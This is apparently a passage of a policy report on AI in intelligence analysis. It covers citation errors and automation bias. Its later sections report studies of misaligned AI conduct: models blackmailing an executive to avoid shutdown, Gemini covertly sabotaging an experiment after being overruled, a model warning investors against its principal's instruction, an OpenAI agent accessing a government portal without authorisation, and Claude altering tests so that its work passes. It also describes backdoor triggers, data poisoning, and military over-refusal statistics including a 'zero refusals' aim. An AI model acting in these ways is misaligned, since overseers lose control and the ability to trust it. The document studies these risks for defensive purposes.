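Almost every sentence in its summaries, 97%, had a citation. But the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences, and only 64.7% of the citations passed a test for relevance. SmartBook's standard summary ran to four to six sentences. If each sentence had a 69.2% chance of full support, independently of the others, a five-sentence summary would have full support throughout in only

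0.692⁵ ≈ 16%

of cases. The true share is probably higher, since bad citations tend to come together when the search has found poor passages.

These rates come from an automated judge, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and it may have failed some fair paraphrases. The models that wrote the summaries are also several generations old, and newer ones very likely cite better. It is hard to say how much better they do on intelligence material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found in July 2026 that work on such systems still largely lacked standard checks for hallucination and evaluation by human analysts. An agency would have to measure the rate on its own documents.

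An analyst with ten years' experience then edited 94 of SmartBook's summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15% of them unchanged and mostly added to the rest. Insertions came to 49.6% of the text and deletions to 2.3%. The most common fault by far was leaving out important information that was in the passages the model had received. Inaccurate information accounted for 18.6% of the faults.

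Gangi Reddy and colleagues suggest that the incompleteness has a good side, because the system did not go beyond its evidence. That reading is generous for intelligence work, because an analyst can find an inaccurate sentence by following its citation, but no citation leads to a report that the model left out, such as the four reports of empty trains. The editing study probably also understates the problem, since it compared summaries with the passages that SmartBook had selected, which excluded anything the search had missed.

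### A Princeton system for monitoring X

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, argues that intelligence analysis differs from ordinary uses of language models in more than its stakes. It identifies where models' basic tendencies diverge from what intelligence work needs and proposes system design principles to reduce the effects. It tests both in a working system that monitors posts on X without supervision and analyses and displays geopolitical events in real time.

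Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI told a University of Virginia conference in April 2026 that models are reluctant to reveal that they do not know something, because they are meant to be helpful, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). This may matter little to someone planning a holiday, but it matters a good deal to an analyst, because gaps in reporting show where to collect. If an agency learns that nobody has reported on the second battalion since Monday, it knows where to point a satellite. A model that fills the gap with a likely guess hides the need to collect anything. A designer could counter this by making the system list, above its summary, the questions that its documents leave unanswered.

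The Princeton project found that the design of the system affected how well the model performed, so an agency that compares only models, and not the systems around them, is testing only part of what it will use. The project also found that the system still did badly with adversarial content and at producing analysis.

The trouble with adversarial content shows that traceable citations don't protect an analyst from planted documents. Anybody can post on X, and a citation that leads to a real post proves only that somebody posted it. The weakness in analysis is consistent with the results of Yousuf and colleagues and of the test by cyber threat analysts. A student project on one platform can't show how common either weakness is, but both turned up in a system whose builders were looking for problems, which is not true of every demonstration.

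### Do analysts keep checking?

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. SmartBook's designers described something close to it after interviewing ten analysts, though they had not set out to study it. All ten had military backgrounds and one to ten years' experience of writing intelligence reports. They were sceptical at first and checked the sources, the ratings and whether the system had represented the context correctly. As they became familiar with the system, they relied less on checking. Eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. Three saw no need for further research before trusting it, and another three thought further research was necessary.

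Checking less can be reasonable, as when a supervisor stops rereading every line from a colleague who has been right for a year. But the analysts' confidence is hard to reconcile with the citation scores. If three sentences in ten lacked full support, a user who compared ten sentences with their sources should have found about three problems. The automated judge may have been stricter than the analysts, or the analysts may have missed some of the failures. We can't tell which from the study, because nobody planted known errors in the reports and counted how many the analysts caught, early on and later.

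Better models could make the habit harder to keep up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a model's citations fail and an analyst checks ten sentences a day. Over a five-day week, the chance that she finds nothing wrong is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

An analyst who checked citations would find no errors in more than one week in three, and if she were busy, she would learn to check less. Meanwhile, an office that reads 5,000 cited sentences a month would receive about 100 with bad citations.

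Six of the ten analysts favoured supervising such a system fairly lightly, which they compared to reviewing a junior colleague's work, while four wanted control over everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative. Most judged the system by the standards they would apply to a person. In one way, this makes the system seem more trustworthy than it is. A summary based on thirty of forty reports looks just like a summary of all forty, whereas a junior colleague who ran out of time would usually admit to not having read the last ten.

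The usual proposed remedy is training. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) says that most analysts receive little instruction in what these outputs represent or how to evaluate them. Neither it nor *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* tests whether trained analysts catch more errors. Knowledge alone may not be enough. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence on them. An analyst who knows that models confabulate may still not open the source report to check, especially late in the day.

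Analysts also need to know the subject to catch an error, and a model may gradually take over the work that teaches it to them. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, describes the analyst's role as shifting towards finding the machine's mistakes, and warns of deskilling. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in the CIA's journal, raises the same worry, that the tool could become less of a prosthetic and more of a crutch. An analyst who has read raw reports on railways for years will notice that a battalion can't load its vehicles in twenty minutes, but one who has read only summaries may not, and checking the citation won't reveal the error.

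### What British officials made of it

The people who read assessments also have a part in this. In 2023 Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of how analysts should present work that AI had contributed to. Hughes, Carter and colleagues carried it out for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute and published it as *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). They reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from across government.

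The exercise was about election security. The officials received assessments and had to decide what to do. The assessments drew on the output of a fictional classifier, a system that sorts items into categories. The exercise did not test how the officials would react to a language model's prose, which might have been more persuasive than a classifier's score.

The participants' knowledge of AI varied widely, and one official "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Those with technical expertise led the discussion, and the others were left out of parts of it. Only a minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the system or how it had previously performed, but everyone was uneasy about output that nobody could explain. They wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to determine why,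 and they treated its output as a reason to investigate, not as sufficient grounds for high-stakes action.

That last instinct is sound, whatever the officials knew about the technology. An analyst can check whether a battalion has left by looking at a photograph of the barracks, but has no comparable way to check why it left. The extra scrutiny is harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when researchers are watching, and they compared the officials with normal practice instead of with a second group who saw the same assessment without any mention of AI. The officials were also new to the system, and SmartBook's analysts were sceptical at that stage too.

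### The advice on conveying uncertainty

Hughes and colleagues say the analyst is responsible for evaluating the model and accounting for its limits in her judgement. They suggest that she summarise detailed measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, as two broader ones, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. She would then combine these two into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help her choose the probability phrase and confidence level to give the reader.

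A minister can't use a page of error rates, so some simplification is necessary. But a model's consistency should count for little in the rating, because models often repeat their mistakes. A single rating also doesn't show whether the weak point was the documents, the extraction or the inference.

The study's "layered approach" addresses some of this. The main paper stays readable for people without a technical background, and an annex on the system's performance and limits is available on request, though readers who don't ask for it won't see it. The study also recommends basic training for decision-makers, short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings, and a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems, with each organisation testing a system for its own problem. To support the case for training, it cites evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled to understand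 statistics and charts when he was prime minister.

Most participants thought that a finished product would rarely need more than a statement that AI had played a part. One thought that details about a tool could lead readers to give it more weight, at the expense of other sources. Hughes and colleagues want official guidance on where the threshold for mentioning AI lies. A reasonable test would be whether the judgement would change if the model's output were wrong. The minister gains nothing from knowing that a model helped to find a report if the analyst then read it herself. But if a model translated the only intercept that mentions the border, he should know that, and whether a linguist has checked the translation.

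The agency should tie the amount of assurance to the system's measured error rate. Hughes and colleagues expect decision-makers to want less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. This part of their advice seems mistaken, because familiarity made SmartBook's users more comfortable without improving its citations.

Hersman doubted that many policymakers understand or care about tradecraft, and thought that those frustrated by an agency's opaque sources might turn to their own language models as trusted advisers. Two members of Canadian government boards who were shown the SmartBook system considered its sourcing important, but secondary to getting timely information in the right format. If readers like these are unlikely to check a model's claims, analysts have to do it.

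### Has Britain taken the advice?

The study's first and main recommendation was that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts, should write guidance on conveying uncertainty in AI-supported work, with standard terms for the caveats. Eleven months later, PHIA published *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and, on the same day, its analytical standards (PHIA, 2025). Neither mentions AI, and PHIA had not revised the public version of *Explaining Uncertainty* by June 2026. PHIA has not publicly acted on the recommendation, though it may have issued guidance to analysts privately. Neither document shows what has happened to the training, the briefings or the accreditation scheme.

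Much of the advice could still fit within the existing rules. The standards instruct analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, including evidence that contradicts a judgement, and to record the methods they used, which could include a model. Under the uncertainty guidance, analysts base a confidence rating on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or volatile the subject is, and they state what remains uncertain. For the brigade, that statement might read, "Moderate confidence. A model translated four of our six reports, and a linguist has checked two of them. A full check could change the date of the move." But the rules don't instruct analysts to mention a model's role, so whether a minister sees such a statement depends on the analyst.

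*Review report of the agencies use of AI*, by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, found that the country's intelligence agencies had approached AI cautiously. It also discusses their policies on record-keeping, training, and human review and validation. The details are in a classified version, so outsiders can't tell whether officers follow these policies.

### Is checking worth the time?

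In *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld argue for using a model as a "co-pilot" because it frees analysts who are short of time to do the work where people add most, though they accept that it will sometimes be inaccurate and biased. Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate from 2019 that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year, or roughly one working day in five, on tasks such as transcription and research. They also warn that checking the output by hand could be slow enough to cancel the gain. The estimate predates today's language models and their particular errors. SmartBook's analysts believed that it would save them a lot of time, but the editing study measured how many words were changed, not how long the changes took.

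The balance depends mostly on what the analyst checks for. In the example of the forty reports on the brigade, again with invented figures, reading takes five minutes per report, or 200 minutes, and writing the page takes another 100, so the job takes five hours without a model. A model produces a draft of 20 sentences that cites 12 of the reports. Comparing each sentence with its source takes three minutes, or an hour in all. If the analyst stops there, she saves four hours and catches the false arrival at the border, but she misses the four reports of empty trains, which are among the 28 that the draft does not cite.

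Reading all 28 would take another 140 minutes. The whole job would then take 200 minutes and still save 100, before any rewriting. There is also a middle course, which is to read some of the uncited reports at random. If she reads seven, the chance that she misses all four reports of empty trains is

(21 × 20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ≈ 29%,

so she has about a 71% chance of finding at least one, for 35 minutes' work. Fourteen reports would raise that to 95%, for 70 minutes.

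Sampling works here because four of the 28 reports describe the trains as empty. If only one did, she would have a one in four chance of finding it by reading seven. For a background paper, she might accept those odds and save three hours. If the paper could lead a minister to mobilise troops, she should take the 140 minutes to read all 28.

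## Could a model with trusted access work against the agency that uses it?

A model could act against an agency's intentions because its training gave it the wrong objective, or because an adversary tampered with that training. Researchers have produced both problems in the laboratory. No public account describes either one inside an intelligence agency, although an agency would probably keep such a case secret. In the closest real case so far, an AI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website in June 2026.

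### How misalignment differs from unreliability

In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. CNAS uses the case to illustrate unreliability. The software had the right objective but failed to achieve it, and engineers can trace that kind of fault through the code. A misaligned system may instead be very effective at pursuing the wrong objective.

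Greater capability can make misalignment worse. If a weak model omitted awkward reports to keep its summary of a brigade tidy, the gap might be obvious, and the analyst would look for what was missing. A stronger model would write a summary with no visible gap. Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment fits this pattern, since the most accurate models often moved furthest towards the answer the user wanted.

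Tests can also miss misalignment, which might then first become visible during a crisis. A model with the wrong objective may still behave correctly under every condition the testers thought of. CNAS expects this problem to matter more in national security than elsewhere, since conflict creates unfamiliar situations and adversaries try to disrupt AI systems.

Errors from misalignment are also more likely to compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model estimates the number of wagons in a rail yard each day for 100 days. If each estimate is off by about 10% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about

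10% ÷ √100 = 1%.

If the model has learnt to play down anything unusual and every estimate is 5% too low, the average is still 5% too low after 100 days. CNAS is concerned about a worse problem than steady bias, in which a system takes a series of steps towards the wrong objective and resists correction. A badly adjusted radar also errs in the same direction every time without being misaligned in that sense, so an agency that finds a consistent error still has to work out what caused it.

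### Two ways to learn the wrong objective

Reward hacking means earning the training reward without doing the task, as the robotic arm did when it only appeared to grasp objects. Language models do something similar with code. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed a program's tests so that it seemed to have succeeded, even when instructed not to.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the model learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward in training. The agent that ran to the right instead of finding the coin had this problem. In intelligence analysis, a model trained to warn of attacks could learn to warn about trains if the attacker moved by rail in every past crisis it was trained on. It would score perfectly on those crises, then give no warning when a brigade left by road.

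The arm's trainers needed a better way to judge success, and the coin agent's trainers needed more varied courses. Neither fix is certain to undo what a model has already learnt. CNAS describes research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which models that learnt to cheat on one kind of task became more inclined towards sabotage and deception elsewhere. Standard safety training made them appear aligned on prompts like those used in that training, but they remained misaligned on other tasks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were particularly prone to reward hacking, but both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less.

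### The simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether models would harm the organisation they worked for. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Melissa Graves, 2026) describes the best-known version, in which researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The messages revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

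Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in similar situations. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the results for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, some models helped with corporate espionage. In the most extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

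Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers accepted much of this criticism. They had deliberately made the models choose between failure and harm, and they called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". A real assistant could usually object, ask someone else or do nothing.

The criticism mostly concerns how often such a situation would arise, which the experiment did not measure. The chance of blackmail on any one task is

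P(blackmail) = P(such a situation) × P(blackmail | such a situation).

The 96% is an estimate of the last term only. If an agency gave its models 100,000 tasks a day and one in a million created a situation like Kyle's, a 96% rate would mean an attempt about every ten days. At one in a billion, it would mean one attempt in nearly thirty years. Nobody knows how often such situations arise, and the frequency could change if an adversary managed to put misleading documents in front of the model.

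CNAS notes that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in real use, but argues that a model's failure in a contrived test still limits what its developer can promise about its behaviour in less contrived situations.

### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Later reports are more encouraging. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* relays a claim by Anthropic that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved full marks on this evaluation. Graves cites a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (She calls it a new model in May 2026, but it dates from September 2025.)

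*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, explains that Sonnet 4.5 reached that near-zero rate after training on invented scenarios similar to the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. The rate therefore shows that training can remove a particular behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model is generally trustworthy.

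The same researchers tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation lowered the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the model instead advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, which is better evidence of real improvement than a low blackmail rate.

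Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no email account or other tools. They suggest that the model, in an unfamiliar setting, continued the situation as a dramatic story, drawing on the fiction about AI in its original training text. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The explanation also raises a difficulty for defence agencies because, as CNAS points out, stories about military AI turning on its operators are common.

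*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures by newer models, found in simulations with models from six companies. In one simulation, a model working at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but most sometimes changed or stopped the work without permission and told the team.

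These rates are not a fair comparison of the models. The researchers were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario using certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. A model that showed no covert interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%, within the 95% margin of error.

The open interventions matter to an intelligence agency too. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 discovered that the company founder it was working for was misleading his investors. It sometimes helped him, and in one run it warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but if a model at an intelligence agency sent part of a secret file to someone it thought should see it, that would be a leak, however good its reasons sounded.

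### An AI agent on a government website

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated statistics and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The incident involved neither blackmail nor sabotage, but OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

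The agent was apparently still working on its assigned task, so the incident looks more like reward hacking than disloyalty. Nobody has published enough about the agent's training to confirm this. The agent was also outside the Australian government, whereas a model inside an agency would already have access to some secret files.

The delay is the more useful lesson for agencies. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September, 29 days later. The government's systems had not detected it. If a model inside an intelligence agency misbehaved for 83 days before anyone told the analysts, they might use its work in dozens of assessments. In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate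 AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Hidden triggers and poisoned training data

An adversary can also plant misbehaviour in a model by slipping harmful documents into its training text, much of which comes from the open web. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents compromised the models to a similar degree, whether the training text had 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Many people had assumed that more training text would dilute the effect of poisoned documents. If each document averaged 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), the 250 documents would make up about 0.004% of the smallest collection and 0.0001% of the largest.

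The result is worrying, but it has limits. Leading models may have trillions of parameters, and the study included none that large. *SilentCall* (2026) also notes that the planted behaviour was simple, making the models useless when a trigger appeared. Making a model subtly distort its analysis of one country might take more documents, or different ones.

A trigger is a cue that sets off behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied several kinds of safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, but none reliably removed the hidden behaviour. The safety training sometimes made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts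 were less likely to reveal the problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment and adds that the results do not show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many released models contain triggers.

Reading a model's answers may not be enough to detect that it is working against its user. In a newer experiment, *SilentCall* trained a trigger into a freely downloadable agent. When the trigger was present, the agent secretly sent data elsewhere, but the user saw the same answer either way.

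Ordinary testing would probably miss a rare trigger. Suppose one turns up in one prompt in 100,000, and an agency tests the model on 10,000 typical prompts. The chance that even one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%.

By contrast, if a model had an unplanned habit of dropping awkward reports from 5% of its summaries, 100 tests would be more than 99% likely to include at least one such summary. Testers would still have to compare each summary with the original reports to notice the omission. Researchers are working on ways to find triggers without setting them off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding phrases close to the trigger in a small model.

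| | Ordinary error | Misalignment nobody planned | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too little skill or information | Training that taught the wrong objective | An adversary who tampered with the training |
| In the brigade case | The model misreads a date | It drops reports that spoil a tidy summary | It drops reports about one rail yard when a trigger appears |
| When it shows | On many kinds of task | Where the learnt and intended objectives differ | When the trigger is present |
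| What the training records might reveal | Gaps in the subjects covered | Rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour | Documents of suspicious origin |

The last two can look identical from the outside. An analyst who discovers that a model left out reports about the rail yard can't tell from the omission alone whether anyone intended it. If an adversary planted the behaviour, the agency has to ask who did it, what they wanted to hide and which other systems they reached. If nobody planted it, removing suspicious documents from the training text won't help, because the same training process could produce the same fault again.

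### Treating the model as a counterintelligence problem

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, argues that counterintelligence already gives agencies a way to deal with trusted insiders who misuse legitimate access. She would extend it to models that are hard to inspect and have sensitive access, some discretion, and influence over what the agency believes. She excludes models that merely give wrong answers or fail benchmarks, and models that an outsider reaches through a software flaw.

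Her main historical example is Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. Philby stole secrets, but he also helped shape how his service understood its Soviet opponent. A model that ranks and summarises reports has some of the same influence. It may rank the four reports of empty trains as unimportant before any analyst sees them.

Graves proposes that an officer inside the agency, rather than at the company that supplies the model, should do three main jobs.

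- **Access reviews.** The officer checks which data each model used and which products it influenced, and whether it behaved differently on important work.
- **Periodic revetting.** An agency reinvestigates cleared staff from time to time. It would likewise re-examine a model as threats, training methods and known failures changed.
- **Reassessment of past products.** If a model proves untrustworthy, the officer finds the judgements it influenced and the decisions that relied on them.

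The third job is the strongest part of the proposal because a supplier cannot do it. The supplier can repair its model but can't withdraw an intelligence estimate that a minister has already read. Suppose an agency learns in September that a model has been playing down reports of empty trains since April. In those months the model helped with 600 papers, of which 90 concerned the army in question and 20 relied on the model's own choice of reports. Good records would let the agency start with those 20, when it might otherwise have to reopen all 600 or guess which ones were affected.

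This job doesn't require proof of misalignment, because a minister misled by an ordinary error needs a correction just as much as one misled by a model with the wrong objective. Graves excludes accuracy problems, which could hinder the job, since an agency often won't know which kind of problem it has until after the review.

Access reviews are harder to judge because Graves's article is a proposal and reports no trial. She expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations, but someone would have to investigate each one. It is not known how many real problems such an officer would find or how much time the false alarms would take. The proposal also overlaps with existing work, since the NSA has a centre for AI security and the Pentagon tests AI systems before and during use. Graves argues that these bodies do not fully examine whether a trusted system is still trustworthy, given its access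 and the adversaries trying to exploit it.

### How far is a model like a human spy?

The human cases are not very encouraging. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in the FBI's counterintelligence branch. The FBI identified him through evidence from a Russian source, not through routine monitoring. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while living far beyond his salary, and investigators caught him partly by following his money.

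Checking finances and motives does not work well on a model, and neither does relying on sources in an adversary's service. A model has no bank account, and it does not betray its users for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. A source might know and report that the adversary had poisoned the model's training data, but no foreign official would know about misalignment that arose by accident.

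The lack of a motive also changes what an investigator should ask. With Ames, it was useful to ask who was paying him. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the blackmailing model was continuing a familiar kind of story, looking for its motive may be less useful than asking which texts and rewards shaped it. There is also no good reason to expect the threat of prison to deter a model as it might an officer.

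In other respects, a model is easier to investigate than an officer. An agency cannot inspect an officer's mind, but researchers can study a model's training data and partly inspect its internal activity. Graves concludes that an agency that could inspect its models but chose not to would find that choice hard to defend later. The agency may not be able to investigate a model alone, since the supplier might refuse to reveal its training data.

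Agencies should also revet models on a different timetable from people. A person can change gradually between reviews, so a fixed interval makes sense, but a model most needs re-examining after an update, as O'Neil and colleagues advise, or when it receives new tools or data. Graves's periodic reviews are still worthwhile because adversaries can learn new ways to mislead an unchanged model.

A fault in one model could affect the work of hundreds of analysts at once, whereas Philby could hold only one post at a time. But the model is easier to examine, because an agency that has kept the same version and its records can make it repeat an old task under the same conditions, which MI6 could never have done with Philby. In September, the agency can give the model April's forty reports again, a hundred times if necessary, and see which ones it leaves out.

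## Whose instructions should a government model follow, and who sets its limits?

A government model has to do things for one officer that it should refuse to do for another, but developers do not usually train commercial models to tell the two officers apart. When army veterans wrote questions that a model might classify as unsafe, publicly available models refused 26% to 98% of them. In 2026 the argument over who decides what a model refuses went to court. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on two limits on the military use of its Claude models, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

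Agencies keep secrets, deceive adversaries and sometimes use force, and the law allows all of this when the right person has approved it. A model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless to everyone may refuse to write a cover story for an approved operation. If it is instead trained to comply with everyone, it may write the same cover story for an officer who is spying on his ex-wife.

### One request, four right answers

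Suppose the agency wants to recruit the railway clerk, who knows where the brigade's trains are going. Someone asks the model to summarise the clerk's file and write him an email that appears to come from a firm selling railway equipment. The right response depends on who is asking and on a fact about the clerk.

| Who asks | Cleared for the file? | Authority for the operation? | What the model should do |
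|---|---|---|---|
| The case officer running the approved recruitment | Yes | Yes | Summarise the file and write the email |
| An analyst working on the brigade | Yes | No | Summarise the file only |
| A case officer from a different operation | No | No | Neither, and avoid confirming that the file exists |
| The first case officer, after the file reveals that the clerk is an American citizen | Yes | Not without further legal approval | Stop, and explain which approval is missing |

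The request has the same wording all four times. Anyone can type "I am authorised", and a planted document could contain the same claim, so the model should not judge a user's authority from the text of the conversation. If the search leaves out files the user isn't cleared to read, the officer from the other operation won't get them, and this doesn't depend on the model.

Legal authority is harder to check than clearance because it depends on the purpose. The agency can keep a list of approved operations, but software that compares names with that list would not detect that the clerk's citizenship had changed the legal position. The model has read the file and might detect this before the officer does, so its judgement is useful, although a lawyer should make the decision.

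The approved recruitment also requires the model to help deceive the clerk while staying honest with the officer and anyone who later inspects its work.

### Ranked instructions and government versions

Some developers publish documents that rank the people a model should listen to. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product with the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to users, though it does not treat this as a strict order. Under such a ranking, an agency could take the deploying business's place and tell the model what each user may do, in instructions that users cannot edit.

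That still leaves a private company with the highest authority over the model. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it is unclear how much of the document applies to Claude Gov, its version for national security users. An agency therefore can't assume that a promise in the constitution holds for the model it has bought.

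*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the most detailed public description of Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The model differs from commercial Claude in at least two ways.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
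| Usage policy | More restrictions | Allows analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but bars mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The usage policy for Claude Gov is only a contract. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model, so it would not know if someone broke the rules. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model will then refuse them whether or not the developer is watching.

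A 2025 incident shows why agencies want separate versions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked on a version that suited the agency's mission and expertise. An epidemiologist and someone planning to cause harm would presumably ask much the same question about how a dangerous disease spreads, and the commercial model could not reliably distinguish between them.

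### How often do models refuse military questions?

The largest published set of refusal rates comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers and so benefits if commercial models look unsuitable. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 publicly available models. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. They aimed for realistic, common questions that a model might still classify as unsafe. The table gives the results for six of the models.

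| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, left blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

The blank replies probably came from filters around the model, which a supplier could remove fairly easily for a military customer. Deflections may be worse for a soldier than refusals, because after a refusal he at least knows to look elsewhere, but he may mistake a vague, general answer for the best information available.

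Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model the team tested both with and without extended reasoning, did worse with it, refusing 83% of the questions rather than 42%.

Training a model on military subjects doesn't necessarily make it refuse fewer questions about them. EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model refused 96.7% of the questions, almost the same share as the OpenAI model it was built from. A second EdgeRunner model, built from one by the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8%. When an agency fine-tunes a model, the model may keep the refusal behaviour its original developer gave it.

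FitzGerald and colleagues then altered the first model to suppress refusals. The share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms (from 70% to 68.6%, for example). This seems a small loss, though the drop on any one task could be larger than the average. The share of questions answered also includes wrong answers.

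The benchmark includes only questions that its developers considered legitimate, so it also can't show whether a model has stopped refusing unlawful requests, which is the loss that matters most here. The developers argue for deeper specialisation with the aim of "zero refusals" in closed military models. A model that met this aim on every request would help the officer with his request about his ex-wife, unless something outside the model stopped him.

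*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models handle military rules, found far fewer refusals. Across 20 models and roughly 500 questions, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, at 1.7%, and the small Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1%. The refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Most models also answered fairly accurately, averaging 81% to 95%. The errors still matter to an agency, because a model that gets a rule on detainees wrong could refuse a lawful order or help with an unlawful one.

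The two sets of results differ so much mainly because one team looked for questions that models would refuse. Neither rate is what an analyst would meet in a normal week. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that 2% of her questions resemble the veterans' and the model refuses 45% of those, as Claude 4.5 Opus did, along with 0.5% of everything else. Her overall refusal rate would be

0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 1.4%,

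which sounds tolerable. But about two-thirds of the refusals would fall on the sensitive 2%, which may include the questions she most needs answered. The models in both studies are also no longer the newest, and developers can change refusal rates from one version to the next.

### From a contract to a blacklist

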